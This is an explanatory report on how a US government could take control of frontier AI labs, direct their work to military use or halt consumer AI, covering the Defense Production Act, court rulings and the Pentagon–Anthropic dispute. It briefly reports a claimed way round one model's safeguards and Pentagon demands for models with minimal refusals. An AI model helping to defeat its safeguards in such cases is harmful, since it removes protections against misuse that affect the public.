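# Could a government take over frontier AI for military use, halt consumer AI, and keep progress going?

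## What would a takeover of frontier AI involve?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer questions, analyse documents and, as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them and sell them to individuals, businesses and governments, including armed forces. Because the same models serve office workers and military planners, people in government and the industry have begun to ask how far a state might go to secure them. The most extreme option is a takeover, in which a government, most likely that of the United States, would take control of the companies, put their work to military use and end service to the public. A financial crash that left the companies in need of rescue could lead to a takeover.

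### Who builds frontier AI

In the AI field, a lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier models. In early 2026, the blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* counted three or four of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. The blogger, jhallard, had worked for some years on the technical side of such a lab. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models on public sale. Money alone is not enough to join them. Meta hired researchers away from DeepMind and OpenAI on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and by jhallard's account it had still not caught up.

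How a government could take over a lab depends partly on the lab's corporate structure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies, so a government could in principle buy either one whole or requisition it (take it by compulsion, with compensation). Gemini is made by a division of Google, and Grok is made by xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. To own Gemini or Grok, a government would have to separate a division from a much larger business or take the parent company too.

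### The parts of a lab

The most visible part of a lab is its compute, the computing capacity it uses to train models, run experiments and serve users. Compute consists of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia or Google, in data centres that need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Labs often rent it. According to jhallard, they have signed purchase obligations worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, largely with the big cloud companies. A government that acquired such a lab's shares would take on its rental contracts and debts, but would not own the buildings or chips it rents.

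A trained model is stored as files containing its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary storage drive. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model. However, the files lose value quickly. jhallard estimates that a model handed to the military would fall behind the best commercial systems within three months, and within a year might trail what skilled hobbyists can run on their own machines. A state that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs a continuing supply of new models, which requires the people and methods that produce them.

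Some of those methods are written down as code, datasets, test suites and records of past experiments. Much of the rest is judgement. Researchers decide which small experiment to trust before they commit months of computing to a large one, and jhallard describes good and bad results inside the labs that nobody could at first explain. This limits what a seizure can achieve. A second lab could use confiscated chips almost at once, but it would have more trouble with improvements designed around another lab's architecture, and a government could not confiscate know-how that nobody has written down. Few researchers have that know-how, and in California, which does not enforce non-compete agreements, they can leave for a rival at any time.

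Labs also depend on individuals and businesses that pay for access, and on investors who cover the wide gap between that income and the cost of the next model. jhallard put the labs' valuations at around 25 times revenue, though the companies were far from making a profit. These valuations rest on an expectation of continued rapid improvement, so a government that undermined that expectation could damage a lab's finances before it seized anything.

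### How a lab makes and runs a model

Pre-training comes first. The model starts as a network with random weights. Software feeds it text and other data in short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before. The software compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode a great deal about language, computer code and the world. A large run uses tens of thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with more questions.

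Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Staff train it on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematical problems or software repairs, and strengthen the patterns that led to success. During post-training, the model also learns to work as an agent and to decline certain requests. These trained refusals are stored in the weights, so a customer cannot remove them by changing a contract or switching off a filter. In a fictional scenario by jhallard, the military obtains the newest version of Claude without the contested terms of service, but the model still refuses some surveillance and targeting work. The military then has to demand a different model, which requires further training.

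Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or do tasks. It uses chips and power but leaves the weights unchanged. As a common rule of thumb, pre-training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, while inference takes about 2 × *N* for each token processed. (In designs that use only part of the network at a time, *N* counts the active weights.) Serving users has therefore taken about as much computing as pre-training once the model has processed 3 × *D* tokens for them. Halting a popular service would free a large amount of computing capacity and leave the model intact.

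Where a model runs also affects how much leverage the lab has. If it runs on servers the lab manages, the lab can cut off a customer's access. Engineers at xAI reportedly used Claude through a coding tool until Anthropic ended their access. jhallard cites this as a sign of how much a few weeks' lead in coding models can matter. The lab has less control over a copy installed on a closed military network, but the military still depends on the lab for the next version.

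### Three separate acts

A government takeover of frontier AI could involve taking control of the labs, turning their work to military use, or stopping consumer AI (the products that labs sell or give to individuals). Each can happen without the others, though people discussing a takeover tend to conflate them.

A government takes control of a lab when it gains the power to decide what the lab does, whether through ownership, board seats or binding orders. It does not then have to put the lab's AI to military use or stop offering it to consumers. A state could own a lab and keep selling subscriptions to the public, as states have run railways and telephone networks, and spend the proceeds on hospitals.

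A government doesn't need to control frontier AI to use it for military purposes, because it can pay for that use. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). This request involved post-training, the most sensitive part of a lab's work, even though the Pentagon was only a customer.

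Consumer AI service could end without a takeover. A lab short of chips might drop individual users to serve businesses that pay more, or a legislature might ban chatbots for the general public without changing who owns the labs or what they sell to the military. A government that controlled the labs would still need a reason to cut off paying users, such as a compute shortage or fear of misuse.

### Three cases

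The acts combine in many ways, and the effects on AI progress depend on the combination. Three cases cover most of the range.

| Case | Who owns the labs | Who decides | Who gets service | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access | Private shareholders | Management, except that military orders come first and on the military's terms | The military first, then businesses and consumers | Customers and investors; the military pays for its own use |
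| State direction | Private shareholders | Government sets the labs' work | The military, other agencies and some businesses; no consumers | Government, with some income from businesses |
| Full nationalisation | Government, which also owns the models and the compute | Government | Government only | Taxpayers |

Under priority access, unlike an ordinary contract, the lab cannot refuse the order or insist on its own conditions. This option requires the least from the lab, which provides its current weights, some inference capacity and support staff. Under state direction, the government tells the researchers what to build next, so it needs their continued effort. The shareholders remain, but the income from consumers stops. Full nationalisation, as defined here, includes the compute, so if a lab rents its data centres, the government would have to acquire them from cloud companies that train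 no frontier model of their own, or build replacements.

The boundaries are less sharp in practice. jhallard's ladder of escalation runs from access through direction to control, roughly the table's order, but its steps do not match the rows exactly. Midway up, the government forces a lab to produce one altered model for the military while everyone else's service continues, which is more than priority access but less than state direction. Higher up, it guarantees a failing lab's loans and compute commitments in return for board seats. The shareholders keep their shares, so such a rescue could give the government a good deal of control without legally nationalising the lab.

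### Where things stand in December 2026

The US military already uses frontier AI under contract. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced deals with eight companies to run their systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement came on 1 May 2026, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a younger AI developer. The group includes suppliers of chips and cloud computing as well as models. Anthropic is not on the list. The Pentagon barred it from military contracts after a dispute over terms of use, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of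 Anthropic* (2026).

GenAI.mil, the department's internal portal for everyday work, added ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wants several suppliers because the lead among them changes from month to month. He told reporters in September that the move away from Anthropic's models on classified systems was about 90% complete (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). If the department can change suppliers within months, it has less need to own one.

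These arrangements fall short of priority access. The companies agreed to them, and at least some military users get worse service than the public. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a privately paid Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the portal offered no way to build agents or connect to an email inbox. This is a single anonymous account of the general office portal, not of targeting or intelligence systems. Still, a military with priority access would be unlikely to accept such service for long.

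On safety the government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia put their names to it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out, the signatories accepted four layers of oversight:

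- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. None of the four layers concerns ownership, military priority or service to consumers.

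The pledges had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board review by the same day. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out. The task force's membership may reveal more about who has control. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, a vice chair, helps to oversee the labs' safety promises and also to run the Pentagon's move from one lab's models to another's.

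In June 2026 President Trump said that the US government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). But as of 6 December 2026, the government has not nationalised any lab.

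## Does the US government have the legal power to take control?

The US president has strong legal powers to make an AI lab serve the military before its other customers. The powers to tell a lab what to build are weaker and mostly untested. No law now in force lets the president take ownership of an AI company by order, though Congress could pass one. For now, most of the government's power over the labs comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president steer private industry towards defence needs.

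### What the Defense Production Act allows

Three of the act's original seven parts, called titles, remain in force. Title I is the one that can compel a company to supply something. The government most often uses it to put a priority rating on an order, which the supplier must then fill before any unrated work. According to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the government regularly uses these orders for defence purchases, including software and IT services. If a lab received such orders, it would have to serve military requests before everyone else's whenever chips were short.

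Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it would rather refuse, if he finds it capable of the work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can make a firm reserve capacity for defence or divert it from one purpose to another. For example, a cloud company might have to set aside part of a data centre for a military training run. The government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But Rozenshtein cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which found that the government had barely used the allocation power since Korea.

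Under Title I, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Compute could pass that test in a shortage. A trained model would be less likely to pass, because a lab can give the military a copy and keep serving everyone else. Title I also excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a lab to train a model but could not use the act to stop a researcher from quitting.

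A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the prison term might worry its executives. If obeying the order delays deliveries to other customers and they sue, the company has a defence.

Under Title III, the president can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to firms that expand production essential to defence. Firms can refuse, so Title III gives the government influence only over companies that want help, as a lab might after a crash. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) points out that the text does not explicitly allow the government to buy shares. The Pentagon nevertheless relied on Title III in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth mining company MP Materials,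 which positioned the Pentagon to become the company's largest shareholder. The government has to notify Congress of Title III deals above $50 million, and some kinds of deal need an act of Congress. But the president can waive these rules in a national emergency, and presidents have done so fairly often.

Title VII of the DPA defines the act's terms and lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used that power in an executive order, since rescinded, that required AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Rozenshtein thinks this precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, though it does not make every demand lawful. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements between industry and government, and a reserve of volunteer executives whom the government can call into service. With the labs'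 consent, those provisions could support a good deal of joint work.

Title II of the 1950 Defense Production Act (DPA) let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities needed for defence. Congress let it lapse in 1953 and has not restored it. Under today's DPA, the government can therefore force a sale or redirect a factory's output, but it cannot seize the factory or the company.

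### The act's expiry date and a bill to change it

Most of the DPA's powers are temporary. By the Congressional Research Service's count, Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, and they have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

Most of the DPA's powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of an August draft of the stopgap funding law, would extend them to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) says the funding ends on 11 December and mentions extensions for a broad range of programmes, but doesn't name the DPA. The act therefore appears to run until 11 December 2026. Another short extension looked likely at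 the end of November, when *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the administration had suggested extending funding to 31 March and some Democrats preferred February. If a new stopgap did not also extend the DPA, the president would lose most of these powers until Congress acted.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would renew the powers for longer, until 30 September 2031, and limit the priority power to national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. For AI, this limit would be weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies himself and dozens have been in force at once.

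The bill's financial limits would constrain a takeover more. The government could not use the DPA to buy shares if it would end up with 15% or more of a company. It could buy shares only in a firm that cannot raise private money on reasonable terms, and would have to sell them as soon as commercially feasible. The bill would also abolish the emergency waivers in Title III. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

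### The steel seizure case

A president with no statute to rely on might claim the power to take over a lab directly from the Constitution. President Truman tried this with the steel industry, and the Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

In April 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union was hours away from a strike when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' managers stayed on and ran the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which neither approved nor forbade it, and the companies sued.

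The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. The president's role as commander in chief did not allow him to seize private plants at home to stop a labour dispute from halting production. Statutes then in force, including Title II of the DPA, did allow some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and complained that the Title II procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Black added that Congress could authorise such a seizure.

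Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

- When Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on circumstances.
- When the action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

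Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had set rules for when the government could seize property, and Truman had not followed them.

If a president seized a lab today, government lawyers would probably argue that Congress has never addressed seizing an AI company, which would leave the president in the zone of twilight. The lab would reply that Congress has legislated on seizing plants in general, attached conditions, and let the broader requisition power lapse. The lab's argument seems stronger because it closely follows Jackson's reasoning, but a ruling in its favor might come too late. The steel case took about eight weeks from seizure to final ruling, and the companies then got their mills back. A court could order officials to return a lab's weights and code, but it would be hard to ensure that no copy remained.

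### Narrower powers that remain

The Military Selective Service Act, the law behind the draft, contains a plant-seizure clause at 50 U.S.C. 3816. It works in steps:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces (or for the Department of Energy).
2. A government agency orders them from a firm able to make them.
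3. The firm must put that order ahead of all its other work.
4. If the firm refuses or fails, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and run it to produce what the government ordered.

The owner receives fair compensation, including rent. A similar clause elsewhere in federal law applies in wartime or when war is imminent. The Commerce Department's priority rules also cite these clauses, so military priority orders would still have some legal basis if the DPA lapsed.

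The clause fits a lab badly. It was written for physical goods, and a court would have to decide whether a file of weights counts as an article or material. The word "exclusively" is also a problem, because labs sell their main models to everyone. A special military version would fit better, and Anthropic has made such models, called Claude Gov, for national security users since March 2025. Even if the clause applied, the government would only get temporary possession of a plant to fill a particular order, not ownership of the company. If the lab rented its data centres, the plant might consist mostly of offices. The clause is more useful as a threat to back up a priority order than as a way to run a lab.

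Other laws control information. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency judges that publication would harm national security. The orders last a year and are renewable, and the inventor can claim compensation. But the orders arise from patent applications, and labs keep most of their training methods as trade secrets. Another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, and the owner can then sue for payment. This helps a government that already has a copy of a lab's code, but doesn't require the lab to provide one.

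Export controls affect more of a lab's business. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with certain foreign nationals inside the United States. In January 2025 it issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. These controls could cut a lab off from foreign customers and restrict whom it employs on sensitive work, but they do not let the government choose what the lab builds.

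Congress could close most of these gaps. It could revive Title II, extend the plant-seizure clause to software, or write a law for the labs alone. Any of these would put the president in Jackson's strongest category, but the bill would have to pass both chambers, and the Senate ordinarily needs 60 votes to end debate.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, but it does not prevent the taking. In most cases the government can take the property first and pay later, after the owner sues in the Court of Federal Claims. Compensation is usually the property's fair market value on the date of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It can cover intangible assets as well as chips and buildings. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court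 held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment.

The government would owe enormous compensation for taking a leading lab. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all Defense Production Act purposes in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the lab's price crashed before the taking, the government would owe less, because a court would base compensation on the price that day.

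The compensation the government owes could depend as much on the form of the takeover as on the market price, as two cases from the Second World War illustrate. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had occupied a commercial laundry for over three years, and the owner had no other plant to serve its customers from. The Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for the lost use of the customer business as well as for the building and machines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the government had ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more essential mines. The Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

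By analogy, a government could owe a great deal for lost business if it occupied a lab and abandoned its subscribers, but might owe little or nothing if it left the owners in possession and ordered them to stop serving consumers. Directing a lab could therefore cost taxpayers much less than fully nationalising it, with shareholders bearing more of the loss. However, a modern court might rule that an order that destroyed most of a company's value was a taking, which would require compensation.

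### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The main recent test of these powers began as a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these events in detail.

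On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not agree, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead invoke the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would treat the company as essential, which is at odds with designating it a risk.

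Anthropic refused, and the government chose to exclude the company. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court, and the two courts reached opposite results.

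On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government's written case was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had backed away from the memo's main concern, that Anthropic might have a back door into models already in military use. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, alter or switch off a model once the military had it. A day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found that hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

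Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that the statute gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his authority, and accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier.

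The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September 2026, a panel of that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a contract dispute during an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. He found no First Amendment violation because the government had acted over Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

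The judges disagreed largely over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The statute covers anyone who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" in a neutral sense, roughly as skilful control, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and hostile acts. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that this could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief on Anthropic's side.

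The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It says a company may decline military business, but it objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems and keeps a "private veto" over lawful operations. That concern is valid if a model might refuse a task during an operation, but it is weaker for the two disputed contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

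On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic warns that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Congress may also change the rules. According to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a defence bill pending in July would bar the government from designating a domestic company as a risk for declining contract terms.

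Under the current rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it, but it cannot order those contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Neither ruling decides whether the government can compel a lab to supply anything. Judges who defer to the Pentagon when it refuses a product may not defer when it tries to seize one from an unwilling owner.

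Exclusion can still put heavy pressure on a lab. Reuters reported that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A lab with less money or more military customers might have given in, but Anthropic's refusal suggests that such pressure cannot reliably give the government control.

### New terms or a new product?

Because Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat, no court has ruled on it. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, argued the day after the February meeting that the government's legal power depends on what it demands. It could demand the existing Claude on different contract terms, or it could demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals.

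If the government wants only new terms, it can argue that it is ordering the same product, with the same weights and abilities. It can also cite the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would probably reply that its usage limits are part of the service it sells, and that Claude without them is a product it does not offer. The Commerce Department's rules partly support the company. By default, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. However, the department can override both exceptions.

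Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government in this argument. The facts in the San Francisco case also strengthen the government's position, because the limits on military use existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could drop them without changing the model.

Forced retraining would be much harder to justify. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let the government make a company produce something it does not already make. Some agencies have claimed this power, but Baker has replied that Congress would need to grant it plainly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court used this approach to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. However, the DPA defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology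 item, which could describe retraining.

The closest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders. The Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, so the government would start from a better position against a lab than it did against Apple.

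Retraining also raises a free speech question. If a lab's choices about its model's behavior are editorial, an order to retrain the model to stop refusing a task could force the lab to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The government might answer that the lab isn't speaking to the public through a model on a closed military network. It could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court upheld a law withholding federal funds from universities that shut out military recruiters, and treated giving recruiters access as conduct rather than speech. Neither case is similar enough to settle the question.

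A lab that received a DPA order would probably comply under protest to avoid criminal penalties, and within days ask a judge to block the order. Many disputes would never reach court. Rozenshtein notes that a threat only has to be credible enough to change a company's behaviour, and legal uncertainty may help the government do that.

### The powers each case would need

| Case | Powers the government already has | What it would still lack |
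|---|---|---|
| Priority access | DPA priority orders, with plant seizure as a possible sanction | Settled authority to override a lab's terms of use |
| State direction | DPA compelled contracts and allocation, Title III money, export controls | Clear authority to demand new models, and any hold over individual researchers |
| Full nationalisation | Temporary possession of a plant under narrow conditions | A statute allowing it to take ownership, and the money to pay for it |

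The government could begin priority access to the lab's current models within days under existing law. The dispute would be about conditions, as it was with Anthropic, and a president would have a fair chance of winning it.

To impose state direction, the president would need a long series of compelled contracts and allocation orders, covering cloud companies as well as labs. The further these contracts and orders moved from existing products towards a research programme set by officials, the more likely a court would be to ask for clearer authority from Congress. An order to stop consumer service would raise further legal questions. If the lab's management cooperated, many of these problems would go away, and Title III money could help pay for the work.

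Full nationalisation against the owners' will would require an act of Congress covering shares, model weights, trade secrets and rented data centres, and Congress would have to provide the money. If the owners were willing to sell, the government would still need legal authority and funds to buy, but not the power to seize anything.

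## Could a government switch off consumer AI?

The US government has already switched off consumer AI once, on a small scale. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both models run on the same underlying model, but Fable had safeguards against misuse and was open to anyone, while Mythos had some safeguards lifted and was limited to a small group of customers. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order on 30 June and access returned the next day.

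Anthropic's customers could still use its older models throughout. A general halt would have to cover every model from every lab, and would need a firmer legal basis.

### Export controls

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

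The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

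The legal basis was uncertain too. Export controls can cover technology shared with foreigners inside the United States, but someone who asks Claude a question sees only the answer, not the weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program even though engineers can, with much work, reconstruct the original code from it.

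*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that Commerce could instead treat particular dangerous answers as controlled information. That might justify blocking some requests, but it is a weaker basis for blocking all foreign use. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

A more basic problem with using export controls to halt consumer AI is that they apply only to foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A lab that checked identity documents could have kept serving Americans.

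### Rationing compute

To cut off American users, the president could try the allocation power in section 101 of the Defense Production Act, which lets him divert scarce goods and services to defence. When President Truman signed the act in 1950, he said it would let the government "cut down the production of non-essential civilian goods" that used critical materials, as the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* recounts. The government had halted civilian car production in 1942 for similar reasons.

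To control the whole civilian market, the government must also meet the act's test of scarcity and military need. *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market* (2014), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the commerce secretary to make that finding in writing and the president to approve it. The finding must state that meeting defence needs any other way would cause civilians "appreciable hardship".

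The rule refers to a "material", but the government has read the power more broadly. President Biden's order on the infant formula shortage, found in the notes to the U.S. Code, covered "applicable services" as well as ingredients, so a court might accept that compute qualifies.

The hardship test suits rationing better than a complete halt. It lets the government manage a shortage when military demand would otherwise badly disrupt civilian supply, but ending civilian service would cause much of the hardship the test is meant to prevent. The government would also have to show that the military needed roughly as much compute as consumers were using.

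An allocation order would take away chips without banning chatbots, so a lab left with a tenth of its compute could still offer the public a small model. This also weakens the free-speech objection. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a rule can burden speech incidentally if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary. An order responding to a real chip shortage would probably meet that test. If officials left the chips idle, a lab could argue that the shortage was a pretext.

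### Wartime powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over communications networks. If he proclaims a state or threat of war, he can order the "closing of any facility or station for wire communication" or let a government department use it. For radio stations, which include mobile phone networks, he only has to proclaim a national emergency. The U.S. Code's *War powers of President* (2010) shows that Congress added the power over wire communication in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. That power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

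The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce warns in *No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025) that the act defines neither war nor national emergency, which gives a president wide discretion. He also writes that no president has used these powers, but the notes to the code list an order on the control of radio stations from 10 December 1941.

It is unclear whether section 706 covers AI services. The act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services "incidental to" transmission, so the government could argue that the definition covers a data centre serving users over the internet. A lab would reply that its servers compute the answers and telecoms companies transmit them. If the lab won, the president could still close the networks, but that would also cut off banks, hospitals and defence contractors.

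Another part of section 706 lets a president give essential messages priority in wartime. It applies only to telecoms carriers, though an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that a president could use it to slow online platforms and the data centres behind them.

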